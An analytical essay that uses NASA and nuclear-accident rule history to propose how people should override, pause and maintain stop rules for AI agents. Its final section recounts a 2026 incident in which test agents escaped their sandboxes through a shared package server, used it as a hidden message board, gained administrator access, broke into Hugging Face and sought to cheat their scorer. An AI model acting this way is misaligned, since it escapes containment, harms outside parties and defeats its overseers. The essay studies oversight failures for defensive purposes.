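| 98 | The crew switch to backup equipment for processing the readings, which restores them |
| 144 | Two fuel cells are back in use |
| 171 | The third is back, and the electrical system returns to normal |

At 98 seconds, John Aaron, the controller who watched the electrical system, had asked for the switch. His instruction, "SCE to AUX," referred to the signal conditioning equipment, which prepared measurements for transmission and had stopped working because the voltage was too low. The instruction was so obscure that neither the flight director nor the mission's commander recognized it.

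Kranz and Covington attribute the recovery to careful planning and training rather than luck. Aaron's recollections suggest luck may have played a part. About a year before the launch, he was watching a test at the launch site when the power dropped and his screen filled with strange numbers. Nobody required him to investigate, but he traced the pattern to the signal conditioning equipment and learned about the backup setting. He recognized the same pattern during the launch.

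Both explanations are probably partly right. NASA's training encouraged controllers to learn systems in that much detail, but it had not produced a rule for this failure. If another controller had been on duty, the same preparation might not have been enough.

Aaron's instruction also carried little risk, because the crew could have moved the switch back if he had been wrong. The Saturn rocket had its own guidance computer and was still flying normally, so the team could continue the flight while they looked for the fault.

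The decision to continue to the Moon was harder. Controllers feared that the lightning had damaged the explosive devices that released the parachutes, which nobody could test in flight. But if the devices were broken, the crew would die on landing whether they came home that afternoon or ten days later, so the risk wasn't a reason to turn back.

### What the good departures have in common

In the well-documented departures from rules, people had direct evidence that an assumption behind the rule was false. They understood why the rule existed, had the authority to act, and usually had something to fall back on if they were wrong. The next table compares four of these departures with the Three Mile Island operators' decision to override the automatic pumps.

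| Case | Time to decide | Evidence against the rule's assumption | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6A | A second or two | Schirra felt no movement | The seats still worked, but perhaps not soon enough |
| STS-51-F | Seconds | Similar sensors had just failed, and other readings were normal | The crew could restore the automatic shutdown if the pump hadn't already failed |
| Apollo 16 | Nearly six hours | Tests and simulations of the backup steering | The primary steering still worked |
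| Starliner | About an hour | Four of the five thrusters fired again | The crew could still back away, though at some risk |
| Three Mile Island | Minutes | None, and the falling pressure supported the automatic system | The operators could turn the water back on, but only if they noticed |

The fallbacks for Gemini 6A and STS-51-F were poor, but both decisions were defensible because following the rule could have killed the crew. The rule called for ejecting on Gemini 6A and for shutting down a second engine on STS-51-F.

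Knowing the reason for a rule takes preparation. In NASA's *Edited Oral History Transcript* (2011), Kranz said that controllers first turned the manufacturer's engineering drawings into their own schematics, then wrote the normal procedures, then the emergency ones. They wrote the mission rules last, and by then they knew what could go wrong and why each limit was there. Kranz and Covington add that separate documents recorded the reasoning behind each rule, including tradeoffs that weren't obvious.

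That knowledge can disappear when people leave. Kranz estimated that he lost around 40 percent of his highly qualified staff between the Apollo and shuttle programs. A team that inherits rules for agents from engineers who have left may know what each rule requires but not when it stops making sense.

People also need to know beforehand who has the authority to decide, as they did with Apollo's Flight Director. After Starliner docked, it was much less clear who would decide how its crew should come home. NASA had not declared the thruster failures a mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, argued that declaring one promptly would have made the lines of authority much clearer. Engineers went to every meeting in case the decision was made there, and some recalled people yelling.

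### The departures that people don't retell

Famous departures from rules are a biased sample. Kranz and Covington open their chapter on flight control with Apollo 12, a natural choice for two people explaining why their methods worked. A controller who wrongly overrode a limit without causing harm would have made much less of a story.

Disasters get investigated, so the record includes some failures. Its largest gap is probably the cases where someone broke a sound rule and no harm followed. Suppose supervisors override a stop rule 1,000 times, and the danger is real in 100 of those cases but causes harm in only 10. The other 990 overrides look like successes, a rate of 99 percent, but in 90 of them the supervisor should have followed the rule and avoided harm only by luck.

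That policy could still do far more harm than good. If one harmful outcome does as much damage as 1,000 unnecessary pauses, the overrides avoided 1,000 pauses but did as much damage as 10,000 pauses would have. Judging overrides by their outcomes would hide this until the first serious loss. NASA's managers were similarly reassured by earlier shuttle flights that had returned with damaged seals.

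In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl broke a sound rule without understanding why it mattered. They kept the reactor running with the equivalent of about 8 control rods inserted, although the rules required a shutdown below 15. In 1992, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its account of the accident, putting more of the blame on the reactor's design. It also found that nobody had properly explained the limit's importance to the operators, who thought it was mainly for controlling how power was distributed in the core. But with so few rods inserted, the emergency shutdown itself could briefly increase the reactor's power.

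The four conditions do separate these failures from the successes. The Chernobyl operators didn't know the rationale, and the Three Mile Island operators had no direct evidence that the automatic system was wrong. The shuttle's managers knew earlier flights had survived, but this didn't show the seals would work in the cold. After ignition, the managers had no fallback.

That is weaker support than it seems, because the conditions and the failures here both come from famous cases. Nobody appears to have collected a representative set of overrides, scored each one against the conditions before learning how it ended, and checked whether the scores predicted the result. People who want to continue may also find it easy to believe they meet all four conditions. For example, the operators at Three Mile Island would probably have said they understood why the pressurizer mustn't overfill.

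A team supervising agents could run the test that spaceflight programs never ran. It could record the reasons for each override at the time and later have someone investigate whether the danger had been real, even when nothing went wrong. With enough cases, the team would learn how often its supervisors are right rather than lucky.

### Why caution needs less proof

Suppose a rule has stopped an agent. Let π be the probability that an alarm of this kind is real, before anyone investigates. As in the calculation for OpenAI's pause rule, H is the harm from letting a real danger continue and F the cost of a needless stop. New evidence has a strength R, which is how many times likelier that evidence would be if the alarm were false than if it were real. Overriding the stop has the lower expected cost only when

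R > (H / F) · π / (1 − π)

If one alarm in ten is real and H is 1,000 times F, the evidence must be at least 111 times more likely if the alarm is false than if it is real. An agent's own explanation will rarely be that strong, so it shouldn't count for much. For example, if agents offer a plausible excuse after 90 percent of false alarms and 60 percent of real ones (both percentages are invented), R is only 1.5. An independent record that someone authorized the action might be 200 times more likely if the alarm were false, which would be enough.

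Now suppose that no rule has triggered, but a supervisor has a bad feeling about what the agent is doing. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the probability that something is seriously wrong during an ordinary run, and let R<sub>0</sub> be how many times likelier the worrying sign is if something is wrong. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

R<sub>0</sub> > (F / H) · (1 − π<sub>0</sub>) / π<sub>0</sub>

With the same costs and a one in 10,000 chance of serious trouble, R<sub>0</sub> needs to be only about 10. A supervisor can therefore pause the agent on evidence about a tenth as strong as an override would require. At that threshold, the chance of serious trouble is only about one in 1,000, so a pause can be justified even when trouble is unlikely.

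A pause also gives people time to find better evidence, whereas continuing can destroy the chance to act on it. A pause that proves unnecessary usually does little harm, unless pauses become so frequent that people start ignoring the signs that prompt them. Any on-call engineer should therefore be able to pause an agent without citing a rule or asking permission, and shouldn't have to apologize if nothing was wrong.

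NASA's decision to bring Starliner home empty was a departure toward caution. The capsule landed safely, so its astronauts, Wilmore and Williams, would probably have survived the trip. But one of its crew module thrusters failed on the way down, and investigators found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. NASA didn't need to prove beforehand that the capsule would fail, though according to The Space Review, some participants felt they had to show it was unsafe. Because of the decision, the astronauts stayed in space much longer and came home on another spacecraft in March 2025.

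This reasoning assumes that stopping needlessly is less harmful than ignoring a real danger. If the two are equally harmful, H/F is 1, and when one alarm in ten is real, the threshold for overriding falls from 111 to 0.11. A supervisor should then override unless the evidence points fairly strongly to a real danger. Schirra and Howard's situation was much closer to this one than to that of a developer with a paused agent, because their rules called for drastic, irreversible actions. Their decisions are therefore poor precedents for restarting an agent. Apollo 16 is a better one, since the controllers stopped first and overrode the rule only after the analysis was done.

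### Overriding a stop rule on an agent

A supervisor who thinks a stop rule is wrong in a particular case could use this procedure, which is a proposal based on the cases above and which nobody has tested:

1. Keep the agent stopped while deciding. If it stopped at a dangerous point, allow only the steps needed to reach a safe one.
2. Find the rule's written rationale and state in one sentence what the rule assumes. If nobody can do this, leave the agent stopped.
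3. Find evidence that the assumption is false in this case. It has to come from a source that the agent could not have written or changed. A deadline, the agent's explanation and a run of earlier false alarms don't count.
4. Ask what the same evidence would look like if the danger were real. If it would look much the same, leave the agent stopped.
5. Take the case to the person with authority to restart the agent, who should not be the one waiting for its work.
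6. Limit the override to one action or one run, give it an expiry time, and make sure that someone can undo the result and stop the agent again.
7. Write down the reasons before restarting, including what would end the override early.

Suppose the company in the credential drill suspends agent 33 for using a database password that isn't on the access server's list. The rule assumes that an agent shouldn't have any password missing from that list. Priya, the engineer who assigned the task, says she issued the password that morning. The on-call engineer checks the password system, which agents can't edit, and finds that Priya issued the password to agent 33 at 9:12. The agent first used it at 9:20, but the access server updates its list only once an hour. A stolen password would be very unlikely to have such a record.

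The head of security restarts the agent for that task only, with read-only access that expires at noon. If the agent uses any other password, the software will suspend it again.

If the password system had no record, Priya's memory and the agent's explanation would not be enough. She could issue a new password through the normal process in a few minutes, without making an exception to the rule. The head of security would still keep agent 33 suspended until someone found out where it got the old password.

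## Keeping the rules current

The head of security made an exception for agent 33 but did not change the rule. The access server still updates its list only once an hour, so the same false stop will happen the next time an agent uses a new password before the list updates. Somebody has to notice the pattern and fix either the list or the rule.

### Revision, waiver and erosion

A revision changes a rule for everyone from a stated date. A waiver lets someone depart from a rule once and leaves the rule in place. Erosion happens when people gradually stop following a rule that is still on paper, although no one decided that they should stop.

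| | Who decides | What it leaves behind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The rule's owner | A new version and the reason for it | The access server now has to update its list every minute |
| Waiver | Whoever has authority over that case | A signed exception with an end date | Agent 33 may use its password until noon |
| Erosion | Nobody | Often nothing | Engineers restart suspended agents without checking the password system, because the last ten alarms were false |

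Apollo's planners provided for waivers as well as revisions. They classed some equipment as mandatory for launch, which normally meant the launch team had to repair any failure in it before liftoff. If the team couldn't do so within the launch window, the Mission Director, who represented the head of the Apollo program, could consult the other managers and launch anyway. The equipment remained mandatory for the next flight.

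Repeated waivers can erode a rule. NASA had waived the constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row before Challenger's, so hardly anyone would have expected it to stop that launch.

### How NASA changed a flight rule

By Apollo 11, Christopher Kraft was Director of Flight Operations and had overall responsibility for the rules. NASA invited proposed changes from any person or organization with something useful to contribute, and handled them in five steps:

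1. The proposer typed the new wording on a form and gave a rationale, marking it as new technical data, a clarification or a typographical error.
2. The assistant flight director checked the form and asked the controllers concerned to agree or object.
3. The Flight Director approved or rejected the change. If he rejected it, the proposer got a copy back and another stayed on file.
4. An approved change went out immediately, as an interim change, to the control team, the NASA offices concerned and the contractors.
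5. The assistant flight director later combined the interim changes into replacement pages, with a sheet listing which pages to swap.

NASA printed the replacement pages on colored paper so people could see at a glance whether a copy included them. It also underlined any limit that the responsible office hadn't yet confirmed, so controllers could tell which numbers were provisional.

Rule changes needed more senior approval as the launch approached. After the countdown demonstration test or the flight readiness test, whichever came first, the Mission Director had to approve any change that affected safety, the mission's objectives or the conditions for launch. He could give this approval verbally if time was short. During the flight, controllers had to tell him about any recommendation to change a rule.

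The last printed revision for Apollo 11 came out on July 3, 1969, 13 days before launch. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) has a similar revision dated October 31, two weeks before that launch, so late changes seem to have been routine. They are risky because a controller who has rehearsed one limit for two months may apply it out of habit after it changes. More simulations reduce that risk, and Keyser says the simulations continued until liftoff.

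Even this system missed some outdated text, though the error was harmless. The Apollo 11 book's appendix on change control, which was meant to prevent such errors, still gave the serial numbers of Apollo 10's rocket and spacecraft.

NASA kept the reasons for its rules in separate documents, so the rules could be short. NASA's *Flight Mission Rule Rationale Document* (1970), written for Apollo 14, describes one limit on the launch direction as "arbitrary," chosen because it left good reserves of performance and tracking coverage. It also explains that every system of the command and service module needed a backup before the crew left Earth orbit because coming home afterward would take a long time or a large maneuver. Both limits look equally firm in a rule book, but a later team could relax the first much more safely.

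A separate volume of explanations can fall out of date. NASA acknowledged that some of the explanations no longer matched the rules, which were changing continuously, and that it would not update the document. An outdated explanation could be worse than none if someone used it to justify departing from the current rule. The Shuttle's planners later printed the reason beneath each rule, where anyone revising the rule would see it.

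They also divided the rules into a general book for all flights and an annex for each one. The 1988 edition of the general book, which the National Academies reproduced, replaced every earlier version in full. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex, STS-120/10A* (2007) lists a numbered change request beside each changed rule, so a reader could trace the change to whoever requested it. An earlier annex, NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex, STS-117/13A* (2007), was on its third set of page changes four days before launch and carried the warning "Verify that this is the correct version before use."

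Rules for joint flights needed more signatures. Russian and Canadian officials were among those who signed NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex, STS-115/12A* (2006). Requiring every partner's agreement makes it hard for one partner to weaken a rule quietly, but it presumably also slows corrections.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing and damaged its heat protection. NASA's design specifications didn't allow for foam debris, but foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981.

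Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger decision and later worked for the board that investigated Columbia, traces in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* how NASA came to accept foam strikes. Engineers had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles from the beginning and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, they treated it as a maintenance problem. After later strikes, they inspected the damage and calculated that the design could tolerate even more, and each decision to accept damage became a precedent for the next.

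The warnings were also hard to interpret. A flight with little damage might follow one with heavy damage, which suggested that NASA had fixed the problem. Unusual strikes seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent ones came to look normal. Over time, NASA lowered the problem's official risk category. That formal decision left some record that the rule was weakening, but the specification against foam debris never changed. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance."

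Engineers had written worried memos about the booster seals before Challenger, but Vaughan found no similar memos about foam. A review that began only when somebody complained might have caught the seal problem but missed the foam problem. To catch both, NASA would have needed a trigger that didn't depend on anyone being worried, such as a count of flights that departed from the specification.

Vaughan puts much of the blame on tight budgets and schedules, though she notes that NASA always stopped flying for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. She also thinks following procedures made managers and engineers overconfident. They had obeyed all the rules about hierarchy and protocol, so they believed they had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

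She warns against judging them with hindsight, since every Shuttle flight had anomalies and the program could not have stopped for all of them. This is a real difficulty, because engineers also learn legitimately by examining an anomaly and finding it harmless. What they need is an explanation of why the next one will be harmless too. A run of safe flights is weak evidence by itself. After n flights without a disaster, the highest risk per flight that the record can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, is

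p<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Columbia's last flight was the shuttle program's 113th. Even if foam had struck on all 112 earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, the risk of losing one that way could still have been as high as 2.6 percent per flight, or about one in 38.

### Allow-rules that pile up

Users of coding agents can weaken a rule in a similar way, one reasonable exception at a time. A developer tired of approving the same test script can write an allow-rule that stops the prompts for that script.

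In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command outright, and another 43 percent had a nearly equivalent rule for a general programming tool such as Python.

Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear what the 5 and 43 percent are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half of them did, or 24 percent of all users. Either figure is high for a permission that makes most other checks pointless.

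The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate it would have reached roughly 58 percent by mid-August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, since it would pass 100 percent within a year. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the growth came from existing users adding rules and how much from a changing mix of users.

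About 62 percent of users had also clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or turned on the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A developer who adds an allow-rule is revising their own settings. At a company that relies on people to review risky commands, these rules together weaken that review. Many of its developers no longer see the prompts, even though its written policy has not changed.

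Claude Code applies the user's own rules before it consults the monitor, so a rule allowing every Python command would let all those commands skip review. Auto mode therefore sets aside the broadest of these rules.

Anthropic's auto mode ignores broad permission rules but doesn't delete them, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to run one action covered by a hard deny may also restore an old rule that lets the agent run any Python command, without a monitor or a permission prompt. Deleting the rule would be safer than relying on auto mode to ignore it.

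Companies can also manage these settings centrally instead of leaving them to each employee. Garner Health did this to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and it no longer depends on manually maintained lists of allowed commands. Under central control, individual exceptions accumulate more slowly, but a mistake in the settings affects everyone at once.

### When a company rewrites its own safety rules

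AI companies also publish rules for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose dangerous abilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

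When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called it "a living document." The revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

The framework constrained OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On August 18, after its agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold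 under the existing rules.

The argument for rewriting rules is that they should follow the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023, well before OpenAI had agents this capable. The company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, by its own account, it had underestimated what the model could do. It would be careless to keep a rule after learning that it rests on a false assumption. NASA replaced dozens of pages of rules in the last month before Apollo 11 for much the same reason.

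The objection is that a rule is not much of a commitment if its author rewrites it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and what the next version of the rules will require. It also profits from releasing the model. The provision about competitors binds the company especially weakly, because it permits looser rules just when the pressure to loosen them is greatest.

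So far, the evidence fits the first reading better. OpenAI applied the old rule to Astra, somewhat to its own disadvantage, before announcing the rewrite. The changes it described in August mostly add restrictions. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The existing thresholds still applied in September, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that, until the new version appears, outsiders can hold the company to little more than its estimate of what monitoring costs. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework, and the second reading could still prove right if that framework requires less of the next Critical model.

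Another question is who keeps the rules current. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. Apollo's controllers divided the work similarly, but one office compiled their rules and Kraft was responsible for the whole book. Jain may have the same overall responsibility at OpenAI.

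Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits the second reading better. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In the third, from February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead. That may be correct, and Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk. But it could have foreseen competition in 2023, so the change doesn't look mainly like a response to new evidence about the danger.

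Companies could make such changes more credible by applying stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models after the one that prompted the change. If a company were convinced the old rule was wrong about its current model, it could publish a waiver naming the model, the reason and the person who approved it. Outsiders could then see the exception, which is hard to do when it is part of a new version of the rules. However, a company would sometimes have to delay a safe model or openly admit to breaking its own rule, and competitors might do neither.

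Outsiders can also check for erosion if they can see what employees do. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes, but the assessors depend on OpenAI for access.

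### A maintenance procedure

A team that supervises agents could adapt these practices as follows. The procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested.

Each rule has one named owner, who keeps its rationale beside it and reviews it after any of these events:

| Event | What the owner checks |
|---|---|
| A new model or version | Whether the rule still passes its old tests, since the new model may reach the same result by another route |
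| A new tool or source of data | Whether the trigger covers it |
| A near miss | Whether the rule took effect, and soon enough |
| Three waivers in the last ten stops | Whether the rule is wrong or people are waiving it too easily |
| A departure that nobody recorded | Whether people have stopped following the rule |
| The rule's author leaves | Whether anyone else can explain it |

The threshold of three waivers is a compromise. If a rule deserves a waiver in one stop out of ten on average, there is about a 7 percent chance that ten stops will produce three or more. Three waivers are therefore a fairly good sign that something has changed, and a false alarm leads only to a short meeting.

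Permissions and waivers should have expiry dates. Prohibitions should have review dates instead and stay in force until someone decides otherwise, because a forgotten prohibition usually does less damage than a forgotten permission. The owner can renew permissions together once a quarter, so that they don't lapse one by one and interrupt people's work. Rules based on unsettled practice need earlier dates. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research, finds that methods for managing agents vary widely in maturity, and that those for systems of many agents are among the least settled.

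Anyone on call may tighten a rule at once, but the owner has to confirm the change within a week so that hasty restrictions don't pile up. To loosen a rule, the owner needs the agreement of a second person who isn't waiting for an agent's work. The looser rule applies from the next run. No agent may edit the rules, and the team keeps rejected proposals on file, as NASA did, so that people can tell when a change has been proposed before.

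Drills show whether a rule still works. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now has a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A team with a similar target could start a harmless agent, give the stop order at a random moment and time how long the agent takes to stop.

The formula for p<sub>max</sub> gives the number of drills needed. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the mechanism could still fail up to 14 percent of the time. Showing that it fails less than 5 percent of the time takes 59 successes in a row, or about two months of nightly drills. Some drills should take place when the system is busy, since the mechanism may be slower during an incident than on a quiet night.

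### When to move a threshold

Suppose the company in the earlier examples stops any agent that sends more than 100 megabytes to an outside address. Developers complain about false stops and ask for a limit of 250 megabytes. The rule's owner counts the false stops each limit would have caused over the past quarter and has the security team run 40 simulated thefts of different sizes on a test system. These figures are invented.

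| Limit | False stops per quarter | Simulated thefts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 megabytes | 150 | 37 of 40 |
| 100 megabytes | 60 | 34 of 40 |
| 250 megabytes | 15 | 26 of 40 |

Raising the limit to 250 would prevent 45 false stops a quarter. Each one takes 20 minutes of someone's time, so the change would save 900 minutes a quarter. It would also let through another 8 of the 40 simulated thefts, or 20 percent.

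The company has found no real thefts in eight quarters, and the developers take this as proof that the higher limit is safe. But eight quarters without a theft are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/8, or 0.375, per quarter. Let S be the minutes saved, λ the number of attempted thefts per quarter and m the share that only the lower limit would catch. Raising the limit is worthwhile if the harm H from a missed theft satisfies

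H < S / (λm)

With the cautious value of λ, this comes to 900 / (0.375 × 0.20) = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours of work. If a theft would do more harm than that, the limit should not go up.

The same calculation shows when to lower the limit. Lowering it to 50 megabytes would add 90 false stops, which would take up 1,800 minutes, and catch another 7.5 percent of thefts. That is worthwhile if a missed theft does more harm than 1,800 / (0.375 × 0.075) = 64,000 minutes, or about 1,070 hours. The company estimates the harm at 500 hours, so the current limit is about right.

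The result depends heavily on the sizes the security team chose for the simulated thefts. An agent that sent data in small pieces would get past all three limits, so the owner also proposes counting each agent's daily total.

The owner then looks at the 45 false stops that a higher limit would have prevented and finds that 40 were nightly backups to the same storage provider. Exempting that provider's address would save 800 of the 900 minutes and leave the limit in place everywhere else. Raising the limit as well would save another 100 minutes a quarter, which would be worthwhile only if a missed theft did less than about 22 hours' worth of harm. The owner approves the exception for six months and leaves the limit at 100 megabytes.

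## The OpenAI agent incident of 2026 as a test of stop rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents crossing their limits several times in the preceding weeks, and each time decided on the spot how to respond. The incident is therefore a way to check whether a simple rule written beforehand would have led to better decisions.

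Almost everything public about those decisions comes from OpenAI, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from the investigation, so no independent investigator has published a check of OpenAI's account of who decided what.

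Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared server running a program called Artifactory. They got out through this server.

### What staff knew and decided

On May 26, agents in training runs found a way to reach the internet through the package server, partly by using tips that other agents had left there as files. The files served as a message board that nobody had intended the agents to have. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, say whether it could stop a run, or report that anyone stopped one.

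On June 27, a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. ExploitGym's agents were supposed to hack things, so a network scan may have looked like ordinary test behavior. According to KQED, the models were told to hack but were not told to leave the test environment. The responders also don't seem to have known that agents had made themselves administrators of the package server the evening before.

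The agents carried on for another week, and late on July 4 their heavy use crashed the server. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and plug-ins that let the agents run their own commands, which showed that the agents had administrator-level control. The responders took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. OpenAI also paused some evaluations. The leaders of this response either did not know about the message board or did not understand why it mattered, although the June responders had identified it eight days earlier.

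OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, after removing the shared credential, blocking the flaw that the agents had used to become administrators and reporting that flaw to the server software's maker. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say who approved the restart or what evidence that person required. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC, and agents reached the public internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06.

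From July 10 to 13, the agents found Hugging Face credentials, used them to break in, and spread through the company's systems. OpenAI's staff didn't know this was happening, so they made no decisions about it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role about a week after the break-in.

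At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, recognized the connection and blocked the evaluation completely.

### The same dates under two fixed rules

Suppose OpenAI had adopted two rules before May:

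1. When anyone confirms that an agent has reached a network, a system or another agent that its run was meant to be isolated from, stop all runs of that type and tell a named incident owner.
2. Keep the runs stopped until the incident owner has reviewed earlier reports of similar behavior, confirmed that staff have closed every known route, and watched a small trial run for a day without a new breach.

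These rules are a reconstruction, and so is the last column of the table. OpenAI's account mentions no such rules.

| Date | Who could decide | What they decided | What the rules would have required (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team, with unclear authority | No stop that OpenAI reports | Stop the runs involved and tell the incident owner |
| June 27 | On-call staff | Let the run continue | Stop all ExploitGym runs |
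| July 5 | Incident responders and their leaders | Take the server offline and pause evaluations | Much the same |
| July 7 | Someone whom OpenAI doesn't name | Resume evaluations | Begin only a supervised trial |
| July 10–13 | Nobody, because nobody knew | Nothing | Nothing |
| July 19 | Incident responders | Begin stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | Stop as soon as they linked the alert to the runs |

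The first rule differs most clearly from what happened on June 27. The responders had already confirmed that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, so under the rule they would have had nothing left to debate. Stopping the agents that day would probably also have prevented the server crash, since the agents first ran commands through their plug-ins on June 29.

However, a stop on June 27 probably would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It came from new runs on a rebuilt server, through a different flaw. OpenAI did stop on July 5, much as the first rule would have required, and the break-in still followed.

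The restart on July 7 therefore probably mattered more. Staff had good evidence that they had closed the known route, but much less that agents couldn't find another. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server had failed on July 6, which might have reassured anyone who noticed, but an attempt succeeded about 35 hours later.

A one-day trial might have revealed the problem, since agents needed only about three hours to get out. But OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and a small trial could easily have missed a rare ability. If 10 agents in 20,000 could have found a way out without help (an invented figure), a random trial of 200 would have included at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time:

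1 − (1 − 10/20,000)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.095

Testers could have improved those odds by choosing the hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI seems to have worked this out only afterward, so whoever approved the restart can't fairly be expected to have known it. But the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and a cautious tester might have wondered what a persistent agent would do when given an impossible one.

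Stopping in May might have prevented the most harm. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while agents could use the message board and the internet route, and its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. An early stop might have kept the model from learning to do this. OpenAI's data show that the behavior increased during training, but not how much of it came from the package server. There was also little evidence in May, and stopping a training run is much more expensive than stopping a test that staff can repeat.

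### How fast the agents moved

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

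OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to compare the agents' speed with the staff's.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents upload a malicious dataset, and a Hugging Face server returns its secrets | 3 minutes |
| The same upload, and working credentials appear on the message board | 29 minutes |
| Agents run code on one Hugging Face machine, then gain administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
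| Alert on July 19, and agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| The same alert, and staff begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Staff begin stopping runs, and OpenAI shuts down a leftover version of the main model | About 10 days |

OpenAI allows 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 minutes to rule out a real violation. The total of one hour is short compared with 13 hours. If monitoring had caught the first command on Hugging Face's servers, a pause an hour later would have come before most of the spread.

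The limits are too long to stop the first theft, however. The agents uploaded the malicious dataset at 04:35 on July 11, and the stolen credentials were on the message board by 05:04. Even if monitoring had noticed the upload immediately, the alert would not have been due until 05:05. Only controls that block the action beforehand, such as a sandbox that really has no route to the internet, can prevent harm that quick.

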